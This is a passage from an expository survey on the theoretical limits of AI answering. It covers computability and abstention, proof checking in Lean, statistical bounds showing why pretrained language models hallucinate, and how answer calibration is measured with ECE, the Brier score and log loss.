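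A standard example shows why such pairs exist. Let A contain the programs that answer "no" when given their own text, and let B contain those that answer "yes". Programs that do anything else, such as run forever, belong to neither. Suppose a system F answers "yes" to every program in A and "no" to every program in B. We can then build a program G that takes the text of any program and runs F on it. G answers "yes" if F does, and "no" if F answers "no" or abstains.

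When G receives its own text, it must answer "yes" or "no". If G answers "yes", it belongs to B, so F answers "no" and G should have answered "no". If G answers "no", it belongs to A, so F answers "yes" and G should have answered "yes". Therefore F cannot exist, even if it is allowed to abstain.

Imamura applies the theorem to Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. The axioms prove some sentences and refute others, that is, prove their negations. A program can list the sentences of both kinds by working through every possible proof. If the axioms are consistent, no sentence is both provable and refutable, and Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser showed that some are neither. The provable and refutable sentences are computably inseparable, so no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to all the provable ones and "no" to all the refutable ones.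 This is true even if the program may give either answer for sentences that are neither.

A program that searches for proofs without a time limit settles every sentence that can be proved or refuted, but it never replies about the others, and a user who is still waiting can't tell whether an answer will come. If the program abstains after a fixed time, it always replies, but it misses any sentence whose proofs are all too long to find in that time. Imamura shows that for some harder pairs of sets, which a program could list only with a halting oracle, even a system allowed to run forever cannot settle every member of both sets.

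These limits depend on the subject. Without multiplication, the theory of whole numbers becomes Presburger arithmetic, which can still express statements such as "every number is either even or odd". There is a program that decides every sentence of Presburger arithmetic, and one that does the same for the theory of real numbers with addition and multiplication. A sound system with full coverage of these theories is therefore possible in principle, although it may take too long to run. Xu and colleagues cite a result that deciding Presburger sentences of length n takes at least 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some positive constant c. Imamura adds that the existence of such an algorithm doesn't show whether a deployed language model will answer correctly.

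People can answer some questions that a sound system must decline. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that no system can be accurate, trusted and as good as humans at reasoning all at once. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain, and trusted if people assume it is accurate.

A variant of the program from the halting proof shows how this can happen. The program asks the system whether the program itself will ever stop. It stops if the system answers "no", and runs forever if the system answers "yes" or abstains. Either answer would be false, so an accurate system has to abstain, and the program runs forever. Anyone who assumes the system is accurate can work this out, but the system can't say so without being wrong. A second system with the same assumption could reach the same conclusion,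 so this doesn't show that people are better at reasoning in general.

### Deciding when to give up

A system that abstains also has to decide when to do so. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, show that this can be difficult even in basic arithmetic. In their example, a patient receives two chemotherapy treatments at rates of a₁ and a₂ units per second. The system must choose durations x₁ and x₂ that deliver a total dose of 1 in the shortest time:

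minimise x₁ + x₂, where a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1 and neither duration is negative

If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the best plan is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the dose takes the same time, so there are many correct answers.

The difficulty comes from the many ways of writing a number. Following Turing, Bastounis and colleagues allow a number in a question to be given as a program that calculates it to any desired accuracy. A rate of 1/2 could appear as "1/2" or as any of infinitely many programs that generate 0.5000… A system can compare two rates with increasing accuracy, and if they differ, it will eventually find which is larger. If they are equal, it will never find a difference, but it can't rule out that one more digit would reveal one.

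Bastounis and colleagues say that a system reasons consistently if it answers correctly however the problem is worded. Suppose that only one problem in a collection has equal rates, and that each problem has a single fixed wording. A specialised program could then always be right by storing an answer to that problem and, for every other problem, comparing the rates until they differ. This fails once the program must accept every possible wording, because infinitely many wordings describe the problem with equal rates and no program can recognise them all.

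The consistent reasoning paradox is that a system which accepts every wording and always answers must be wrong infinitely often, even though a specialised program could solve the same problems in fixed wordings. The wrong answers come from questions built around the system's own code. Such a question can contain a number whose program simulates the system until it chooses a treatment, then sets a later digit to favour the other one. For a system written in MATLAB, the question need be only about 3,300 characters longer than the system's code. Bastounis and colleagues note that the code for basic arithmetic is enough to build such a question, but a neural network doesn't usually have separate code for arithmetic.

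These errors would also do no harm in the chemotherapy example. If the two rates first differ at the thousandth digit, choosing the slower treatment is formally wrong, but it lengthens treatment by far less than anyone could measure.

The remedy Bastounis and colleagues propose is to give the system a time limit of M minutes. If it finds a difference between the rates within the limit, it says "I know" and gives the correct answer with an explanation. Otherwise it says "I don't know". It is never wrong, and with a large enough M it will solve any problem in the collection except the one with equal rates. They call the rule that decides which questions a system answers its "I don't know" function. They prove that without M, no program can answer everything except the problem with equal rates, because it would have to recognise every wording of that problem. As with the search for proofs, a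 system that hasn't yet succeeded can't tell whether further effort is hopeless.

They also claim that an artificial general intelligence "cannot be 'almost sure'". They mean that no checker, even a randomized one, can judge the system's answers correctly with probability above one half on every possible input. That rules out a guarantee for each question, but not calibration, which concerns averages over many questions.

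Bastounis and colleagues say that chatbots will not be trustworthy until they implicitly compute an "I don't know" function. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) more cautiously adopts the function as a target that benchmarks should encourage. It doesn't apply the theorem directly to language models, because it doesn't claim that current models reason consistently in the sense the theorem requires.

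### Proof checking as a form of abstention

In mathematics, a system can be sound without being able to judge its own reliability. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel checks them step by step. Checking a finished proof is computable, even though no time limit is enough to find every proof. Suppose a system pairs a language model with Lean, reports a result only when the kernel accepts the proof, and otherwise abstains. The system will not report a false theorem, however many bad arguments the model produces.

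Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, measured the coverage of such systems on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five AI models each had up to $300 and 72 hours per problem to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 problems (3 per cent), and the other models settled none. On the remaining problems, the models ran out of time or money, much as the system of Bastounis and colleagues gives up after M minutes. Some of the failures may not reflect a lack of mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and still be unable to write it in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom also note that a conjecture might be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case no budget would be large enough.

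The benchmark's soundness depends on the Lean kernel, the software around it, and the formal statement of each problem. The software accepts a proof only if its statement is identical to the official one, because a model could otherwise pass by proving an easier theorem that resembles the conjecture. When an AI system had translated a problem into Lean, Bloom checked the statement by hand.

A proof from 2026 shows why the wording matters. OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and published the proof both as an ordinary mathematical paper and in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that Lean establishes the theorem but show that the Lean proof does not always follow the paper. For example, one lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function using four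 extra derivatives of another function, while the closest result in Lean needs five and is therefore weaker. They claim only that Lean has not checked the paper's argument, not that the paper is wrong.

They demonstrate the problem with a simpler case. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, while the original equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it because the theorem is true, but the user's argument was still wrong.

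A chatbot that checks its mathematics in Lean but answers in English still depends on a translation that Lean does not check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is in general harder than the halting problem. Most everyday questions have no formal proof to check. Kalai's birthday, for example, doesn't follow from any axioms, so a model has to learn it from data or look it up.

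## Errors forced by learning from limited data

A model that learns birthdays from text can't learn those the text leaves out. Several statistical results derive a minimum error rate from such gaps, which the computability theorems don't provide. The statistical results apply to ordinary facts and hold even if everything in the training text is true.

Most of them apply to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Developers then train the resulting base model further to make a chatbot.

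### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) studies facts that follow no pattern. Its example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. If the training text doesn't mention this lunch, a model can't work out what she ate from the rest of the text. But a model that has learned how to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two compared.

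They imagine a source that produces documents at random with fixed probabilities. Each document states at most one such fact, and the training data is a sample of these documents. The missing mass is the chance that the next document from the source states a fact that is not in the training data.

Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but the Good-Turing estimate approximates it. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents. This equals the chance that a training document removed at random states a fact found in no other training document. A new document from the source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so its chance of stating a new fact is about the same.

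Suppose that 100 million training examples each give somebody's birthday, and that 20 million of them are about people who appear in no other example. The missing mass is then about 20 per cent. A base model that imitates the source well will also give birthdays for unfamiliar people about 20 per cent of the time. It can only guess these dates, and 364 out of 365 guesses will be wrong, so nearly 20 per cent of its birthday statements will be false.

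The model can't avoid this by giving unfamiliar birthdays a probability of zero, because the pretraining penalty for each piece of text is −log of the probability the model gave it, which is infinite when that probability is zero. To predict new text well, a model has to give some probability to facts it has not seen, and this leads it to guess when it generates text.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem makes this precise. In its simplest form, with probability at least 99 per cent,

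hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the source, in a sense explained below. The third term depends on the ratio of true statements of this kind to plausible false ones. For lunches, far more combinations of person, food, place and day are false than true. If falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one and n is a million, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.007. If half the lunch reports appear only once, a calibrated model must hallucinate at least 49 per cent of the lunch reports it generates.

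(This version of the bound is useless for birthdays. False dates outnumber true ones by only 364 to 1, so the third term comes to 0.82. A later theorem handles that case.)

The bound can't be improved much. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that memorises the training facts and, with probability equal to the share of them seen only once, outputs a random unseen statement instead of a memorised fact. The model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than that share.

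The theorem also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source. This assumption fails when, for example, someone eats the same lunch every day, and a model that learned the habit could make fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala prove weaker versions of the bound that still hold when there is some pattern.

More data does not necessarily solve the problem, because in many collections a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows, and developers remove duplicates from training text. But the bound gives no reason to expect errors on facts that the text repeats. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that pretrained models rarely get country capitals wrong.

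The theory therefore doesn't explain some of the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala discuss lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented legal cases, and made-up references to books and articles. Most publications appear in several places, such as library indexes and their authors' websites, so few of them should be one-off facts. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many references.

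### Two meanings of calibration

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala use "calibrated" in a special sense, here called distribution calibration. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for each probability z, the statements it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in the source. The definition compares how often the model makes a statement with how often the source does. It doesn't cover the model's confidence that the statement is true, so the title doesn't imply that a model with accurate confidence has to state falsehoods.

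A model can be perfectly calibrated in this sense even when almost everything it produces is false. This happens when it gives the same probability to every plausible statement, true or false, because the average over all of them then matches automatically.

Answer calibration, by contrast, compares confidence with accuracy. Suppose the training text always answers birthday questions with a date, and 20 per cent of the questions put to the model concern people who don't appear in that text. The model answers the other questions correctly, with confidence 1. The table shows three ways it could handle the unfamiliar people, assuming it reports its confidence separately from its reply.

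| Reply about an unfamiliar person | False dates, as a share of all replies | Distribution calibration | Answer calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random date, with confidence 1 | About 20% | Yes | No |
| A random date, with confidence 1/365 | About 20% | Yes | Yes |
| "I don't know" | None | No | Yes |

A model that attaches a confidence of 1/365 to its guesses has accurate confidence and can use it to decide when to abstain. Abstaining breaks distribution calibration, because the model now answers "I don't know" a fifth of the time and that answer never appears in the training text. Subtracting the resulting miscalibration of 0.2 from the missing mass of 0.2 gives a lower bound of zero.

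Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They expect training after the first stage to reduce hallucination but worsen calibration. Kalai and colleagues also mean distribution calibration when they write in 2026 that aligned models should be poorly calibrated because they should not hallucinate.

Some of the evidence makes the two senses of calibration easy to confuse. Kalai and Vempala reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The two senses nearly coincide on such a test. In error-free text, the letter that follows a question is the right answer, so a model that predicts how often each letter follows also predicts how often that letter is right. The chart therefore can't show whether a chatbot that answers open-ended questions must give up accurate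 confidence to stop making things up.

### Producing answers is harder than judging them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues generalise the result to errors of any kind. They compare a model's task with a simpler one called Is-It-Valid, in which a judge sees a piece of text and decides whether it is valid or an error. Half the test items are valid texts drawn from the source, and half are errors drawn evenly from all the plausible ones. Their theorem is

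err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error;
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model misjudges when it serves as the judge;
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and of plausible errors;
- δ is a simple measure of distribution miscalibration.

The model serves as a judge by accepting any text to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and rejecting the rest. The quantity δ is the difference between how often the model's output passes this threshold and how often text from the source does.

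The proof has a separate case for each of the judge's two kinds of mistake. Each error that the judge wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Wrongly accepted errors therefore add at least twice their share of the test to err.

The judge can also reject valid text. Suppose a share b of the source's text falls below the threshold. Rejecting it adds b/2 to err_iiv, because valid text makes up half the test. The model's output falls below the threshold with probability at least b − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, consists of errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

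When the prompts are questions, the theorem uses separate counts of valid and wrong answers for each one. In the birthday example there are 364 wrong dates per person, so the threshold is 1/364. A model that spreads its guesses evenly gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects every date for an unfamiliar person, including the right one. Unfamiliar people account for 20 per cent of the questions, so err_iiv is 0.1. Since δ is zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 0.2 − 1/364, or 19.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9 per cent.

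Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model's output passed the threshold more often than the source's text, the developers could improve its predictions by lowering all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. Once training has reached a minimum of the penalty, no such improvement remains, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

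Kalai and colleagues also allow the training text to contain "I don't know". For facts with no pattern, they prove that with probability at least 99 per cent

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and the singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once. Replies of "I don't know" don't count as answers. For the 100 million birthdays, the bound is about 18 per cent when δ is zero. The paper also describes a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most 20.1 per cent. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone would be 0.9, so the bound would be worthless.

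Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't help, because people write it when they lack the answer themselves, and the model may lack different answers. A base model that imitates them learns how often to abstain on a given kind of question. When asked about unfamiliar people, it will abstain about as often as the writers did and guess the rest of the time.

The same theorem covers errors unrelated to missing facts. A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If "she" and "he" are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

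Kalai and colleagues put the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in this group too. Models receive the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate, they describe a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system makes no errors, but it can answer only the questions in its database and the sums its calculator can do. The theorem doesn't rule it out because its δ is large. They attribute the persistence of hallucinations after further training largely to benchmarks that reward guessing.

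### Giving up calibration is not enough

A badly calibrated model could still make things up. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that innovation forces the errors in Kalai and Vempala's setting. A model innovates if it gives any positive probability to statements outside its training data.

Let K be the maximum number of facts and U the number of statements missing from the training data. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each has at most a K/U chance of being a fact. A model innovates if it gives some positive probability to at least one unseen statement, and that statement is false with probability at least 1 − K/U. With a million facts and a billion unseen statements, an innovating model has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of hallucinating at some positive rate, whether or not it is calibrated.

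That rate could still be tiny, so Das and Srivastava also bound it from below. With the same numbers, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that 98 per cent or more of the model's new output, weighted by probability, is false. A model can spread its probability over many new statements or concentrate it all on a few, but it cannot determine from the data which few to choose. Within this framework, a model is certain to avoid these errors only if it never states anything new.

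Much depends on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for statements about what strangers ate for lunch, but it fails for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can produce endless new true statements. Das and Srivastava suggest that the statements could be all strings of words up to some length, but then the assumption would make a grammatical sentence no more likely to be a fact than a random string of words.

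Their definition of a fact is also unusual because it counts anything the source could produce as a fact and everything else as a hallucination. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks is a hallucination. Taken literally, the definition also makes "I don't know" a hallucination if the source never contains it. Kalai and Vempala avoid this by always counting an empty statement as valid.

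Das and Srivastava tested the link on small models that predict each word from the previous few. They trained the models on 2,350 short customer reviews and measured how much of the output was new. A person and four language models judged whether each text could be a review. The share of texts that failed this test closely tracked the share that was new. The result is weak evidence about plausible falsehoods, because the test measures whether a text reads like a review, and a fluent review of a meal that never happened would pass.

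They add that feedback could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation, if someone can check a model's output and adjust the model accordingly. Neither their theorem nor Kalai and Vempala's covers a system that checks its new statements before making them.

### Truth at the price of variety

Another line of work drops probabilities and studies what a learner can achieve with unlimited examples. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) treats a language as a set of valid strings. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages and sees the strings of the true one in some order. It succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only new strings that belong to the true language.

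Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. After seeing 12 and 20, the learner can narrow the true set to the multiples of 1, 2 or 4. It can safely produce 8 or 24, because multiples of 4 belong to all three.

E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed that for most lists of candidate languages, no learner can reliably identify the true language from valid examples alone. Decades later, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can still generate valid strings for every list of infinite languages, because doing so doesn't require knowing exactly which language is the true one.

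A learner can't safely choose the first candidate that fits the examples. The multiples of 1 include every whole number, so they fit any examples, and a learner that started there would keep producing odd numbers even if the true language were the even numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner considers only candidates that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier candidate that also fits. After enough examples, any candidate listed before the true language that still fits must contain it, so the true language passes this test. Any later candidate that passes must lie inside the true language, so the learner can safely use the last one that passes.

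A learner that avoids false outputs may have to leave out true ones. If it outputs only multiples of 4 and the true set is the even numbers, it never produces a false output but omits half of the set, including 2, 6 and 10. If it switches to the even numbers, it risks producing 6 when the true set is the multiples of 4. In this example the conflict is temporary, because the smallest number in the true set eventually appears in the data and identifies the set, but for many other lists of candidate sets the conflict is permanent.

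Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether this loss of breadth was necessary. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas showed in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that it is for a large family of models. For many collections of languages, such a model must either produce some invalid strings when it goes beyond its training examples or suffer mode collapse, failing to produce the full range of valid strings. Charikar and Pabbaraju also found in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) that breadth makes the task harder.

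Full breadth requires a model to be able to produce every valid statement. A chatbot can be useful without that, just as a system that abstains can be useful without full coverage. These results concern what happens after unlimited examples, and they don't measure how much variety a model would lose in practice.

### Detecting errors without examples of errors

If a model can't avoid errors while it generates text, a separate program might still catch them. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility in the same setting. A detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model can produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the correct verdict about whether everything the model can produce is true.

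They prove that this is possible for a collection of languages exactly when a learner could identify the true language, which Gold and Angluin showed is usually impossible. As an example, they mistakenly claim that no detector exists for the collection of sets of multiples. If the true set is the multiples of k, then k eventually appears, and from then on k is the largest number that divides every example. A learner can therefore identify the true set, so by their own theorem a detector exists.

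A different list does show the problem. Suppose the candidates are the sets {1, 2, ..., n} for every n, together with the set of all positive whole numbers. Suppose also that the model can produce any positive whole number, so it hallucinates unless the truth is the full set. An adversary shows the detector 1, 2, 3 and so on until the detector declares the model free of errors, which it must eventually do because the truth could be the full set. The adversary then repeats the numbers already shown until the detector changes its verdict, which it must do because the truth could be only those numbers. By alternating between these two steps, the adversary eventually shows every positive whole number, but the detector never settles on a verdict.

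Detection becomes possible for every collection when the detector is given labelled examples of false statements as well as true ones. The detector classifies the model as free of errors until it receives a statement labelled false that the model can produce, and from then on it classifies the model as hallucinating. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback.

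The support is limited, because the labels must eventually cover every possible statement, so people have already done most of the checking that the detector is meant to do. The verdict also applies to the model as a whole, while a user wants to know whether a particular answer is false. Kalai and Vempala note that language models commonly give every string some positive probability. Such a model can always produce a falsehood, so the verdict on it is known in advance. These theorems don't settle how well a detector could judge individual answers.

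### Conflict inside the model

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, by Michal Karpowicz, attributes hallucination to how a model combines what it already knows. Karpowicz treats the model's internal components as bidders in an "auction of ideas". When they all hold and contest the same fact, no method of combining their reports can be truthful, add no confidence beyond what they supplied, keep every relevant component involved and give the best available answer all at once. The auction is a doubtful premise. Truthfulness is hard to secure in a real auction because bidders may gain by lying, but a component of a trained network only carries out a calculation and has nothing to gain. In the version closest to a real model, the amount of added confidence depends on how the analyst divides the model into parts and assigns credit to them. Karpowicz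 defines hallucination as this added confidence, so a correct answer can qualify, and acknowledges that the theorems don't prove that any output must be false.

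## How calibration is measured

To measure answer calibration, researchers put a set of questions to a model, attach a confidence to each answer, mark each answer right or wrong, and compare the confidence with the marks. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions with these results:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 65 | 65% |

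The model is overconfident on the first group and well calibrated on the second. Giving all 100 answers a confidence of 0.65 would remove the calibration error but, like the constant rain forecast, would be uninformative. Which set of confidences is better depends on which common measure is used.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, call for calibration metrics to become standard in benchmark reports. They distinguish four kinds of calibration. This section covers how to measure the kind they call semantic, in which confidence reflects correctness.

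### Where the confidence comes from

One source is the probability the model gave its own answer. In the earlier birthday example, "15 June" had a probability of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because their probabilities are products of more factors, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. For "15 June", this average corresponds to a probability of 0.1. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this correction but note that it has little theoretical justification. Even with this correction, the probability applies only to a particular wording. A model that always gives the same date may split its probability between "15 June", "June 15" and "the 15th of June", so that each one looks doubtful.

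Researchers can also ask the model, in a follow-up question, how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any chatbot, but the reply is generated text, and nothing makes it follow the rules of probability. Under those rules, the confidences in incompatible answers to one question shouldn't add up to more than 1. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, drew 16 replies per question from a Qwen model and added up its stated confidences in the different answers. On average, the total differed from 1 by about 5.

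A related method, often called P(True), prompts the model to label its own answer true or false. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". This can differ from the model's probability of generating the answer in the first place.

Yona and colleagues use agreement among repeated answers as their confidence score, which needs no such question. Matta and colleagues point out that this relies on the usually unstated assumption that variation between samples reflects uncertainty about the facts. The assumption fails at temperatures near zero, where almost all samples agree even when the model is guessing.

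Semantic entropy summarises the whole spread of answers in one number. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

where the sum runs over the groups and P(C) is the probability of group C. In the simplest version, P(C) is the share of the samples in that group. Ten answers that all agree give an entropy of 0, groups of five, three and two give 1.03, and ten different answers give ln 10, or about 2.30.

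Two answers go in the same group if another language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. This can split answers that a person would treat as equivalent. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave "1 October 1998" and others only "1998". The method put these in separate groups, which wrongly indicated uncertainty. Yona and colleagues count only contradictions as disagreement, so these answers would agree under their rule.

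Semantic entropy describes a question, not a particular answer, and it isn't on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers have to convert it into a probability before comparing it with accuracy, for example by fitting a curve to answers already marked right or wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates finding a more informative score, calibrating it, and choosing a threshold for answering, because improving one need not improve the others.

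A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Farquhar and colleagues trained one to predict whether an answer would be right, and it performed worse on datasets unlike its training data. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains probes to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Training these probes doesn't require answers marked right or wrong, and using them doesn't require drawing many samples for each new question. However, they miss errors the model makes consistently.

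### Calibration error

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis against the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. In the 100-answer example, the point for confidence 0.5 lies on the diagonal and the point for 0.9 lies below it, at 0.75, which indicates overconfidence.

In practice, confidences usually take many values, so researchers sort them into ranges, called bins, and plot the average for each bin. The number of answers in each bin also matters. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that nearly all the confidences stated by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were either near 25 per cent or between 80 and 100 per cent, so the middle of the model's diagram would be based on very few answers.

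Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |a_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number of answers, a_b is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and c_b is their average confidence. In the example, the ECE is 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.09. If every answer had a confidence of 0.65 instead, the ECE would be 0.

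Matta and colleagues instead square the gaps, average the squares, and take the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps. This raises the calibration error from 0.09 to 0.116, so two papers can report different calibration errors for the same results.

### Bins and small samples

A tiny change in confidence can greatly change ECE. Suppose the 20 right answers at confidence 0.5 move to 0.501 and the 20 wrong ones move to 0.499. With ten equal-width bins, 0.5 is the boundary between two bins, so the right answers now fall in a bin with 100 per cent accuracy and the wrong ones in a bin with 0 per cent. ECE jumps from 0.09 to 0.29. With 15 bins, all 40 answers stay in the same bin and ECE remains 0.09.

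Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, avoid these jumps by replacing the bins with overlapping bell curves. Let cᵢ be the confidence of answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a curve K of width σ,

smooth ECE = ∫ |(1/n) Σ K(t, cᵢ)(yᵢ − cᵢ)| dt

where t runs from 0 to 1. Each answer contributes its error, yᵢ − cᵢ, to the area around its confidence. Right answers at 0.501 and wrong ones at 0.499 almost cancel, since their curves nearly coincide. The width matters, because very wide curves would cancel errors at quite different confidences. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the width at which the resulting error equals σ itself. For the 100 answers, smooth ECE is about 0.09 both before and after the tiny change.

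Small samples inflate ECE even when a model is perfectly calibrated. If such a model gives ten answers with 50 per cent confidence, the number of right answers will differ from five by 1.2 on average, which is a gap of 0.12 between accuracy and confidence. ECE uses absolute gaps, so deviations in opposite directions don't cancel across bins. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 equal-width bins. The measured ECE was consistently well above zero.

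Fewer bins would reduce this effect, but wide bins can hide real errors by averaging overconfident answers with underconfident ones. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that bins containing equal numbers of predictions give less biased results than bins of equal width. They also proposed a rule that adds bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. When they used ECE to choose between ways of correcting the confidences of ten image classifiers, the standard measure identified the best method for three of them, and their rule identified it for seven.

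The overconfidence in the 100-answer example is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the 60 answers at 0.9 really had a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the answers were independent, 45 or fewer would be right less than once in a thousand trials. The apparently perfect calibration at 0.5 is less certain. If the true accuracy were 60 per cent, 20 or fewer of the 40 answers would still be right about 13 per cent of the time.

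### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A right answer at confidence 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, a wrong one adds 0.81, and any answer at 0.5 adds 0.25. The example's score is (45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 40 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.226, while the constant confidence of 0.65 scores slightly worse, at 0.2275.

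The score is strictly proper, which means that the only way to get the best expected result is to report the true probability. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model reports c, the expected score is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when c equals q.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe a split of the score that goes back to Allan Murphy in 1973. When answers are grouped by identical confidence, as in the example,

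Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135. Despite its name, lower is better.
- Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy lies from the overall accuracy, 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.65)² + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.65)² = 0.015.
- Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.

The constant confidence has perfect reliability but no resolution. Overconfidence worsens the original confidences' Brier score by 0.0135, but separating a more accurate group from a less accurate one improves it by 0.015, so they score slightly better than the constant despite being worse calibrated. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that a better Brier score can't be credited to calibration alone.

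Log loss is also strictly proper. It is the average of −ln c for right answers and −ln(1 − c) for wrong ones. It heavily penalizes errors made with near certainty, and a single wrong answer at confidence 1 makes it infinite. The log loss is 0.670 for the original confidences and 0.647 for the constant, so the constant does better on log loss, though not on the Brier score.

### Ranking and coverage

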